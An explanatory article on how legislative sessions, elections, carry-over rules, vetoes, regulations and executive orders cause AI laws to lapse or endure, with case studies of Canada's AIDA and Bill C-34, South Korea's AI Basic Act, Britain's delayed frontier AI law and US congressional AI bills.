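# How election and legislative calendars make AI laws fragile, and what makes them last

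## In what ways can an AI rule lapse or be reversed?

Laws on artificial intelligence are made through the same process as other laws, and that process follows a calendar. A legislature sits for a limited term, usually divided into several sessions, and voters can replace its members and the head of government every few years. A bill *lapses* if it has not become law when the time runs out, even if nobody voted against it. Rules that have been adopted can also end later, when a new legislature repeals them, a new president withdraws them or they reach an expiry date.

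AI rules have ended in several of these ways. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended at the prime minister's request, as the law firm Blakes noted at the time. Two weeks later, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. A rule's *durability* is how long it stays in force, and officials keep applying it, after the people who made it have left office.

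To see how an AI rule can lapse or be reversed, suppose a legislator wants every *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report its safety test results to the government. A similar bill, introduced in the US House in June 2026, would make these developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). California already has a related law, Senate Bill 53, which took its place in state law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They must also send a state emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill digest at CalMatters, a California news organization.

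### From draft to signature

The legislator's first problem is time, and how much there is depends on the kind of legislature.

In a parliament on the British, or Westminster, model, a term contains sessions of no fixed length. *Prorogation* formally ends a session without an election. In Canada, the Governor General, who represents the Crown, prorogues on the prime minister's advice. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *The Parliamentary Cycle*, government bills that have not received Royal Assent, the Crown's formal approval, end with the session. The House can restore such a bill to the stage it had reached, by unanimous consent or by a motion after debate. Otherwise ministers must start again. Bills from ordinary members have survived prorogation almost untouched since 2003. Mondaq's *Parliament is prorogued* notes that officials can also go on approving regulations, because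 that work does not involve Parliament.

*Dissolution*, the end of a parliament before a general election, ends every pending bill, whoever introduced it. Canadian law schedules the general election for the third Monday of October in the fourth calendar year after the last one. But a prime minister can ask for an earlier date, so the sponsors of a bill that would create a reporting duty cannot be sure how long they have to pass it.

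*Carry-over* is a rule or motion that lets a bill continue in the next session from the stage it had reached. The British House of Commons has a standing order for it, which only ministers can use, according to UK Parliament's *Carry-over of bills*. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's guide for drafters, *Carrying Over Bills* (2024), ministers may carry over only government bills, and each bill only once. A carried-over bill lapses twelve months after its first reading unless the House extends the period, as it did in 2021 when it allowed the Environment Bill two years. Bills cannot be carried over a dissolution, except for "hybrid" bills, which affect particular private interests as well as the general public. In October 2019 ministers carried two bills into a new session of the House of Lords, one on sentencing and one on the Birmingham Commonwealth Games, but lost both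 when Parliament dissolved for an election.

In the United States, unfinished bills lapse only at the final adjournment of each two-year Congress. *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016), a report by Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service, gives this rule and puts the end of each Congress's term at noon on January 3 of an odd-numbered year. Each Congress has two annual sessions, and a bill from the first remains available in the second without any special motion. After the November election, the outgoing members can still pass laws until the term ends, in what Americans call a lame-duck session. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI in Washington at the start of December 2026. Their sponsors have until January 3, 2027, to get them passed, and after that must begin again in a new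 Congress.

State legislatures vary much more. The constitutions of 28 states limit the length of sessions, according to Andrews's 2017 primer for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Four legislatures, including Texas's, hold a regular session only every other year. In 2026 New Mexico's regular session ran for 30 days and Colorado's for four months, while Michigan's ran all year. States also differ on whether bills can carry over from one year to the next. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for lobbyists, shows carry-over in 27 states in the state-by-state table of its *2027 Legislative Session Dates*, but its summary gives the number as 23. California and New York let bills carry over from 2025 to 2026 but not from 2026 to 2027, and Colorado allows neither. Under California's constitution, a first-year bill survives only if it has passed the house where it began by January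 31 of the second year, as Micheli (2022) explains in *The Return of Carryover Bills*.

A bill that passes both houses can still face a *veto*, a president's or governor's refusal to sign it. A US president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned for good in the meantime, in which case the bill fails through what is called a pocket veto. Eleven states give their governors a similar power, according to MultiState, and in Idaho legislators cannot override any veto that comes after they adjourn. A bill that passes in the last days of a session is therefore the easiest to stop. Its sponsors can try again, often with a narrower bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047, on frontier models, in 2024 and then convened a working group. The group's report led to Senate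 Bill 53, which a California Assembly analysis called much narrower than SB 1047.

### From signature to enforcement

Even after the reporting duty becomes a statute, no company has to report anything until the *effective date*, when the duties begin to apply. According to Steptoe's *Tracking key legislative protocol issues*, state laws usually take effect 60 or 90 days after enactment or after the legislature adjourns, unless the bill sets its own date. AI bills often set a later one. The draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three federal proposals, would allow emergency halting orders almost at once but delay most other measures by 18 months. If a president signed it in August 2027, most of it would first apply in February 2029, after the next presidential inauguration. Opponents would have those 18 months to postpone or amend duties that no company had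 yet had to meet.

The statute will probably leave details such as which tests count, in what form and how soon to an agency. The agency settles them by *regulation*, a binding rule that it writes under powers from the legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), a US agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), publish the final text and wait at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. A change of president during this process puts the rule at risk. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) found in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that new administrations typically tell agencies to stop work on their predecessors' unfinished rules and withdraw those not yet published.

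Courts have limited a new administration's power to withdraw pending rules. On the day of Trump's first inauguration in 2017, the White House chief of staff ordered agencies to withdraw pending rules, including one to protect show horses from abuse. That rule was already open to public inspection but had not yet been published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, held that the agency could not withdraw it at that stage without public notice and comment. Once a regulation is in force, the agency must repeat the full rulemaking procedure to repeal it. It must also give good reasons, which courts review, and consider people who have relied on the old rule.

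The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel a recent regulation. Both houses pass a resolution that the president signs, and the Senate needs only a simple majority, not the 60 votes that most contested bills require. Congress has 60 legislative days to act, meaning days on which it sits. If it adjourns before they are up, the next session gets a new 60, so a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Trump signed a record 22 such resolutions in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Nine of them applied to actions outside the usual window or the usual meaning of "rule", and one cancelled a land-use plan from 2022.

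A legislature can *repeal* the statute by passing another law to end it. A *sunset clause* ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Entrenchment* makes a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority or a popular vote. A state law can also be lost through *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would override state AI laws, so the reporting duty in California's law could lapse even if the state's legislators never amended it. The three December proposals, by contrast, would leave stronger state laws in place.

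A president who did not want to wait for Congress might have imposed the duty by *executive order*, a written directive to federal agencies. A later president can revoke such an order without Congress. In 1992, for example, George H. W. Bush issued an order requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) uses this sequence to illustrate how poorly such policies last.

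A rule can also remain law but have no effect. Congress may forbid an agency to spend its appropriated money on carrying out a regulation, and an executive order cannot draw money that Congress has not appropriated. Officials may also leave a duty unenforced, so that reports arrive late or not at all and nobody pays a fine. Legislators who foresee this can give the work to an *independent agency*, a public body whose leaders the government of the day cannot freely dismiss or direct. These leaders often have *removal protection*, which means that by law they can lose their posts only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. A *standing mandate* gives a body a duty or power that lasts without periodic renewal, but it does not supply a budget.

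### Who must agree

How easily the reporting duty can lapse or be reversed depends heavily on the legal instrument that contains it. The table shows this for US federal law. *Guidance* here means an agency's published view of what the law requires, which is not itself binding.

| Instrument | Who must agree to create it | Who must agree to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | One member of Congress, to introduce it | Nobody: it lapses when the Congress ends |
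| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | The same |
| Agency regulation | The agency, under a statute and after public comment; the White House reviews significant rules | The agency, by the same process; or Congress and the president by law |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president |
| Guidance | The agency | The agency |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | On the common view, the president, where international law permits |
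| Company pledge | The company | The company |

The Senate must consent to a treaty by a two-thirds majority (Congressional Research Service, *International Law and Agreements*, 2018), which makes a treaty harder to create than a statute. Yet the Constitution does not specify how treaties end, a Service finding highlighted by Aftergood (2017) in *Withdrawal from International Agreements, & More from CRS*. Bradley (2018) reports in *Congressional-Executive Agreements* that many commentators have concluded, largely from long practice, that a president can end a treaty alone, at least when international law permits it.

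How hard a statute is to repeal also depends on the system of government. Repealing a US federal statute requires the agreement of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, and often no single party controls all three. In a Westminster system, a government with a secure majority in the lower house can normally repeal its predecessor's statutes as easily as it passes its own.

### Did the calendar cause the loss?

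Nearly every loss has a date attached to it, which makes it tempting to blame the date. Three questions help to check:

1. Was there a fixed date on which the measure would end, or become open to quick reversal?
2. Would it probably have passed, or stayed in force, if its supporters had had more time?
3. Did a new office-holder choose to end it?

The calendar caused the loss if a bill had the votes but a fixed date ended it, and no new office-holder stopped it. A bill without the votes fails because its coalition is too small, and it would probably have failed at a later date too. When a new president revokes an order, the cause is a change in the coalition. The election put an opponent in office, but the order would have stayed in force if the new president had left it alone.

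Nobody in Washington can choose to move the end of a Congress from January 3, but a Canadian prime minister chooses when to prorogue Parliament. A government that does so accepts the risk to its own bills.

The hardest question is whether a bill would have passed with more time, because it asks about something that did not happen. How far the bill had got and whether anyone revived it afterwards are both evidence, but observers can still disagree. The magazine Policy Options argued that some of the Canadian government's health bills that fell in early 2025 would otherwise have had ample time to pass. Yet National Magazine's *Death on the order paper* recorded that few bills of any kind had passed the previous autumn, because Conservative members were holding up business in a dispute over documents. Both may be right, in which case more weeks would have helped only if the obstruction had stopped.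 Opponents have most reason to obstruct when they can see an end date coming.

Carry-over gives bills the extra time that their sponsors say they lacked, so it provides a rough test of whether time was the problem. In Hawaii, 2,555 bills carried over into 2022, where they competed with 2,644 new ones, and Fukumoto (2023), in *Bills that die one year rarely pass the next*, argues that such bills seldom succeed. This does not prove that time never matters, because the bills left at the end of a first year are likely to be the weaker ones. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a stalled bill needed only a few more months.

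The clearest evidence that dates can matter by themselves comes from the Congressional Review Act. Biden's officials finished their most important regulations early in 2024, before the exposed period opened that August, so the new Congress and president could not use the Act to cancel them, though they opposed many. Five of the 13 rules that Congress cancelled in the ordinary way had come out late because of court-ordered deadlines, which advocacy groups had won to speed the rules up. Still, leaving aside rules under such deadlines, Congress cancelled only two of more than 100 major rules from the exposed period. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the analysis in The Regulatory Review, credits careful selection by the White House office that reviews regulations, which he ran at the time. The late rules were also exposed only because the Republicans had won the presidency and both houses. If Biden's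 party had kept the White House, a rule from December 2024 would probably have been about as safe as one from March.

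## What happens to AI bills when a parliament's session ends or its leader changes?

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a bill to make companies control the risks of their most consequential AI systems. It lapsed in January 2025, two and a half years after ministers introduced it. In Britain, the Labour Party promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. South Korea's AI bills lapsed when the legislature's term ended in May 2024, and the next legislature passed an AI law within seven months.

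### AIDA and Bill C-27

Justin Trudeau's government introduced AIDA on June 16, 2022, as one of three acts in Bill C-27. The other two were a new privacy law for businesses and an act to create a privacy tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*.

AIDA would have placed its main duties on the companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, check that their precautions worked, and publish a plain-language description of each system. They would also have had to tell the minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The minister could have ordered an audit, or told a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Breaking these duties could have brought a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.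 For the worst conduct, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury, the maximum would have risen to C$25 million or 5%.

The bill left the cabinet to define a high-impact system later, by regulation, and the commissioner who enforced the act would have been an official in the industry minister's department. In March 2023 the government estimated that the law would take at least two years to come into force after it passed. On that estimate, Parliament had to pass AIDA by October 2023 for its duties to begin before the general election due in October 2025. If it had passed in 2024, a new government could have inherited an act with no duties in force and unfinished regulations.

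Canada's House of Commons approved the bill containing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in principle in April 2023, ten months after its introduction, and the industry committee began hearings in September. In November, François-Philippe Champagne, the minister sponsoring the bill, sent the committee long amendments. They named seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose models. The committee began reviewing the bill clause by clause in April 2024. Members started with the privacy part, got stuck on the proposed tribunal, and had not reached AIDA when the session ended.

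On January 6, 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament until March 24 so that the Liberal Party could choose a new leader. Prorogation also dissolves legislative committees, as Blakes points out, so C-27 lost the committee that had been studying it. The House could in principle have restored the bill by a motion when it returned, but Mark Carney, the new prime minister, called an election on March 23, the day before members were due back. Voting was set for April 28, according to Wagner, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG.

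Two other digital bills lapsed on the same day, according to Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact*. Bill C-26 would have imposed cybersecurity duties on telecommunications, energy, finance and transport companies, and Bill C-63 would have regulated harmful content on online platforms. Earlier bills from Trudeau's government had also lapsed in August 2021, when it called an election two years early.

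| Bill | Subject | Introduced | How it lapsed | Next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-11 | Business privacy | November 2020 | Dissolution, August 2021 | C-27, June 2022 |
| C-36 | Online hate speech | June 2021 | Dissolution, August 2021 | C-63, February 2024 |
| C-26 | Cybersecurity | June 2022 | Prorogation, January 2025 | C-8, June 2025 |
| C-27 | Business privacy and AI | June 2022 | Prorogation, January 2025 | AIDA not revived |
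| C-63 | Online harms | February 2024 | Prorogation, January 2025 | C-34, June 2026 |

Canada's prime minister chose when the session ended in both 2021 and 2025, though he was under much more pressure to resign in 2025. The government introduced C-36 on the last sitting day before the summer of 2021 and called an election less than eight weeks later, so members never debated it. It is hard to believe that a government eager to pass the bill would have timed it this way.

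### Would AIDA have passed with more time?

Many Canadian lawyers thought AIDA was in trouble long before Trudeau resigned. Fasken's bulletin attributes the trouble to a lack of consultation before the bill appeared and a first draft that left most of the substance to regulations. Those two faults led the government to make a third mistake, trying to redesign the law while Parliament was still examining it. AIDA was also an odd fit for a bill mainly about privacy, and Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* describes its inclusion as a big surprise to many people.

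Bundling AIDA with privacy reform slowed both. Fasken describes a broad consensus that Canada's privacy law for businesses, then nearly 25 years old, needed reform, and that reform might have moved faster on its own. AIDA was held up by a dispute over a privacy tribunal that had nothing to do with AI. The Speaker of the House had already ruled that AIDA was different enough from the rest of the bill for members to vote on it separately at second reading. Ministers could have split the bill after that ruling but chose not to.

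AIDA did win its second-reading vote in a House where the government had no majority, so at least one other party was willing to let it proceed. The November 2023 amendments at least partly answered the complaint about vagueness. The autumn of 2024 was also an unusually bad time for government bills in Ottawa, because of the Conservative obstruction over documents. That dispute tied up the floor of the House, but C-27 was in committee, where members could still meet and vote.

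Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Bill C-27 awaits fate after Canada's prime minister resigns*, blamed every party for failing to update the privacy laws, not just Trudeau's resignation. He also pointed to delays in committee. He thought the bill was unlikely to pass as it stood, even if the Liberals had found allies to delay the election.

What happened to the other bills supports him. By December 2024 the cybersecurity bill, C-26, had passed the Commons and the Senate, and needed only the Commons' agreement to a Senate amendment. It would probably have become law with a few more sitting days. Fasken predicted it had the best chance of revival, and Carney's government reintroduced it as Bill C-8 in June 2025, less than two months after the election. The government did not reintroduce AIDA. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the same month that the country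 had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

So prorogation caused the loss of C-26, but AIDA would probably have died anyway, and prorogation mostly determined when. An ordinary parliamentary timetable would have given AIDA at most nine more months, with a summer recess in the middle, and the committee had already spent nine months discussing just the privacy part without finishing it. The Liberals stayed in office and could have brought AIDA back at any time, so its loss did not depend on the other party winning.

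### South Korea's second attempt

A lapse can matter little when legislators still want the law, as South Korea shows. Under its constitution, bills carry over from one session to the next and lapse only when the National Assembly's four-year term ends. In February 2023, a subcommittee merged seven AI bills into one. Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected to the bill's basic principle of permitting AI products first and regulating them afterwards, and the bill stalled in committee for more than a year. It lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on May 29, 2024.

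Members of the new Assembly soon introduced their own AI bills. A committee merged 19 of them in November 2024, and the Assembly passed the result, usually called the AI Basic Act, by 260 votes to one on December 26. The vote took place during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on December 3, the Assembly had impeached him on December 14, and it was about to impeach the acting president.

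The act supports the AI industry and also imposes duties on companies. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or lending, must manage risks and provide for human oversight. Companies must also label the output of generative AI, and developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce safety risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), far below what AIDA proposed.

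These duties took effect on January 22, 2026. By then South Korea had a president from the other main party, Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025. His government kept the effective date but announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The act therefore survived a change of president between being signed and taking effect, but it remains largely untested without fines.

A dispute over the bill's content probably held it up until the Assembly's fixed term ended in May 2024 and the bill lapsed, which delayed the law by seven months. The bill had already spent 15 months in committee, and no new office-holder chose to stop it. More time might have helped, since most members clearly had no objection to an AI law in principle. Canada's AIDA faced a similar dispute and a similar deadline, but it had no counterpart to the majority of 260 that supported the Assembly's bill after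 the election.

### Canada's Bill C-34

In June 2026, Canada's government returned to AI with Bill C-34, which it calls the Safe Social Media Act. The bill descends more from the online-harms bills of 2021 and 2024 than from AIDA. It would create two laws, a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The commission would be the regulator and has the same name as a body proposed in the lapsed Bill C-63.

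In AI, the bill would mainly affect chatbots. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would have a duty to act "responsibly". They would have to lower the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content, and set up crisis procedures for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. These rules are much narrower than AIDA, which would have covered systems that screen job applicants or set priorities in a hospital.

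C-34 has moved much faster than AIDA, getting through second reading in less than five months rather than ten. Second-reading debate began on October 21, 2026, and by early November the bill was with the heritage committee, which had planned at least 16 hours of hearings. On December 5, only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to start on amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals fell short of a majority at the 2025 election but now have one, so they can vote down any amendment they dislike.

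C-34's drafting, though, looks much like its predecessor's. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who has followed all of these bills closely, is one of C-34's sharper critics. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), he counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a commission that does not exist yet. During the debate, one member of Parliament defended this delegation by claiming that a bill settling everything would run to 1,500 pages. Geist calls that claim implausible in a later post, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

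There is a case for leaving detail to a regulator, because chatbots change faster than statutes, but doing so also makes the law less durable. If Parliament passes C-34 in 2027, the cabinet and the commission will need time to write the rules, and a later cabinet that disliked the law could leave some of its share of them unwritten. Collins (2026) reports in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that opposition members have asked how far the commission's authority would extend. According to Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, the campaign group OpenMedia asked for the commission to be more independent in testimony on November 24.

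The chatbot duties are also part of a bill whose most disputed provisions concern other subjects. C-34 would bar children under 16 from social media accounts until the commission approves a platform's safety plan. MediaPolicy.ca thinks a blanket ban would be open to challenge under Canada's Charter of Rights, since a French court blocked a similar one. Conservatives are also attacking the bill's definition of hate speech. AIDA too was hurt by sharing a bill with disputed measures, but the Liberals had no majority then. Now they do, and the next scheduled election is in October 2029. If Carney prorogued Parliament before then, his majority could restore the bill by motion, so the calendar is a minor danger to C-34 as long as ministers want it to pass.

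### Britain's promised law

Britain never had an AI bill that could lapse when a session ended. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, as saying that Labour would turn the voluntary codes on frontier AI into law and make the leading laboratories release their safety data. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's program for the session, mentioned finding the appropriate legislation but listed no AI bill.

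Ministers then delayed the bill repeatedly. By June 2025 they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, and did not expect to introduce it before the next session. In September Liz Kendall replaced Kyle while the party faced mounting criticism for not delivering, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. By March 2026 the government was arguing that there was no hurry. Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, reports that the AI minister thought the AI Security Institute, the national testing body, did not need more statutory powers. The minister said the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

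Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 through a change of Labour leader, without a general election. In his first days he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the promised bill. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the AI Security Institute moved to a new department around the prime minister, the business department took over frontier technologies and AI adoption, and the culture department took over a government team that builds AI tools. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one.

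Ministers had decided before the change of leader that they could do without an AI law, at least for the time being, and the new government has mostly kept to that decision. Labour had by then held a large majority for two years without introducing a bill. The next general election is not due until 2029, so no fixed date prevented it from legislating. Kanishka Narayan, who held the AI brief as a junior minister under Starmer, kept it under Burnham and gained the right to attend cabinet. The reorganization certainly delayed work by some months, and any official who had been drafting rules on compulsory testing before release now had a new employer and new ministers to persuade.

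### How the Online Safety Bill survived

The Online Safety Bill, an earlier British bill, went through worse political turmoil and still became law. It made platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content and protecting children from harmful material. Theresa May's government published the first plans in April 2019, and Boris Johnson's government introduced the bill on March 17, 2022. The session ended six weeks later, but the Commons had voted to carry the bill over to the next session.

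Johnson resigned as party leader that July, when the bill was at report stage, where the whole Commons considers amendments. Ministers took it off the timetable, and some of the candidates to succeed him attacked it as a threat to free speech. Liz Truss's seven-week government did not bring it back to the Commons. Rishi Sunak's government did in December 2022, after removing the most disputed part, duties about content that is legal but harmful to adults. The Commons passed the bill in January 2023. A month later Sunak broke up the department responsible for the bill and moved the bill to a new one, which Burnham would abolish in 2026. The bill received Royal Assent on October 26, 2023, the last day of the session. It could not have continued into a third session, because ministers can carry a bill over only once.

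The bill needed carry-over to survive, since without it ministers would have had to start again in May 2022 with a divided party. Truss or Sunak could still have dropped it, but neither did, partly because child safety had strong support in both main parties. Sunak could also bargain by giving up the duties about adults and keeping the rest. The AI bill of 2026 had not been written, so a new prime minister had no text to trim and no stage to resume from. A new leader has to abandon a bill publicly if it is already before Parliament, but can drop a promise of future legislation by not mentioning it.

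This also casts some doubt on the claim that Britain could regulate quickly if things went wrong. Parliament can move very fast in an emergency. It passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, but that act mostly gave powers to existing bodies. The Online Safety Act took 19 months from introduction to assent, and four and a half years from the first plans. Ofcom, the regulator, then spent well over a year writing the codes that brought the act's main duties into effect.

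### The October clause and the argument over testing

The Burnham government's statements changed tone several times during the fall of 2026. In early September, ministers declined to support Labour backbencher Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI but were "exploring" narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A week later, a spokesperson said the existing rules might not always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On September 23, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, in a letter that the full range of interventions was still under consideration.

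At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan was much less open to a new law. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centers to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, which falls short of a ban. Narayan also missed the main issue, since British users mostly depend on models that American companies train abroad.

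The government then turned to a bill already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services, had been introduced in November 2025 and had survived Starmer's departure. On October 12 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that ministers would consider using the bill against emerging threats and would set up a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. They tabled an amendment on October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation (regulations) would follow.

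People disagree about how much power this clause would give ministers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that it would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This hostile reading is much broader than the official emphasis on incidents, but it could still be right about the wording, because governments often take wide powers for narrow purposes. The extent of the powers will depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

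A clause added to a well-advanced bill needs no new slot in the session's program, and it passes if the bill passes. However, it can cover only matters within the bill's subject. A cybersecurity bill can deal with attacks and incidents, but would be an awkward place for a general duty to test models before release.

Ministers have since rejected that duty. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He set out four principles, including independent verification, but did not commit to new laws, which Khan criticized the next day in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).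 On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He argued that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. Constantin (2026) adds in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models, which companies now grant voluntarily.

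The day before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for this kind of testing to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports both positions. Byrne also disagrees with Reynolds, saying that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), his committee, which wants a new AI regulator, had listed the lack of any statutory right of access to models as one of the gaps in British law.

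The disagreement depends on whether companies would withhold their models from a country of nearly 70 million people over a testing requirement, which nobody knows. Developers have kept selling in California under Senate Bill 53, but that law requires published frameworks and reports, which cost less than a compulsory test, and many of the companies are based in the state. Reynolds's fear is more plausible for the institute's early access, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement without losing customers.

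None of these reasons concerns parliamentary time. Britain's government has the votes, more than two years before it must face an election, and a draft clause in a bill already moving through Parliament. It plans to focus on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20, and has kept the option of introducing domestic protections before those talks finish. If the talks run past 2027, ministers who then want a law will have to introduce it late in the parliament, when an approaching dissolution threatens any unfinished bill.

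## Why do so few AI bills survive a two-year US Congress?

Congress has no equivalent of a British carry-over motion, so every bill that the 119th Congress has not enacted will lapse on January 3, 2027. Most of its AI bills were never close to passing, which is also true of bills in general. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced about 16,000 bills on all subjects, and only 274 measures, fewer than 2%, became law.

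The number of failed AI bills depends on what counts as an AI bill. Congressional Digest's *Congressional Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 13 new ones for September 2025 alone. A year later, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number before the two chambers in the dozens. The broad list in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a bill against fraudulent online advertising and another to help copyright owners learn whether developers had trained models on their work. Neither had moved past introduction by June 2026. Bill counts also miss text that sponsors move into a larger measure, so a bill can seem to have failed even though its contents became law. By any count, neither Congress has passed a law that requires frontier developers to test their models or report on them.

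One AI bill, the Take It Down Act, did lapse mainly because time ran out. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. The Senate passed it without objection in December 2024. House leaders then added it to a year-end spending bill, but dropped it when they drastically shortened that bill after attacks from Trump and Elon Musk. The act lapsed on January 3, 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it that month, the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May, four and a half months after it had lapsed.

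### Where the time goes

Most bills never leave the committee they are first sent to. The chair decides whether to hold a *markup*, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Responsibility for AI is unusually scattered because it touches so many subjects. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* puts AI within the jurisdiction of more than two dozen congressional committees.

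In the Senate, a contested bill then needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. This procedure, called cloture, takes time even when 60 senators support it. After the leader files a motion, the Senate must let a full day pass before voting on it, and if the motion passes, opponents can insist on up to 30 more hours of debate. They can force the Senate through this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. A majority leader who also needs time to confirm judges and fund the government will rarely spend a week on a bill that might fail anyway.

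Congress has less time to legislate in its second year than the calendar suggests. Every House seat and about a third of Senate seats are up for election that November, and members spend August and most of October away from Washington. A bill still in committee at the end of July has only a few weeks in September and the lame-duck session after the election in which to pass.

Senate Democrats spent much of the 118th Congress preparing to legislate on AI. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote laws on it. In July 2023 he predicted a legislative package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. In May 2024 his Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap that left the drafting to committees, with less than eight months before the Congress ended. Hickok and Rotenberg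 (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer for doing much of this work in private. That secrecy may have hurt the chances of passing AI bills, but the delay hurt them more obviously.

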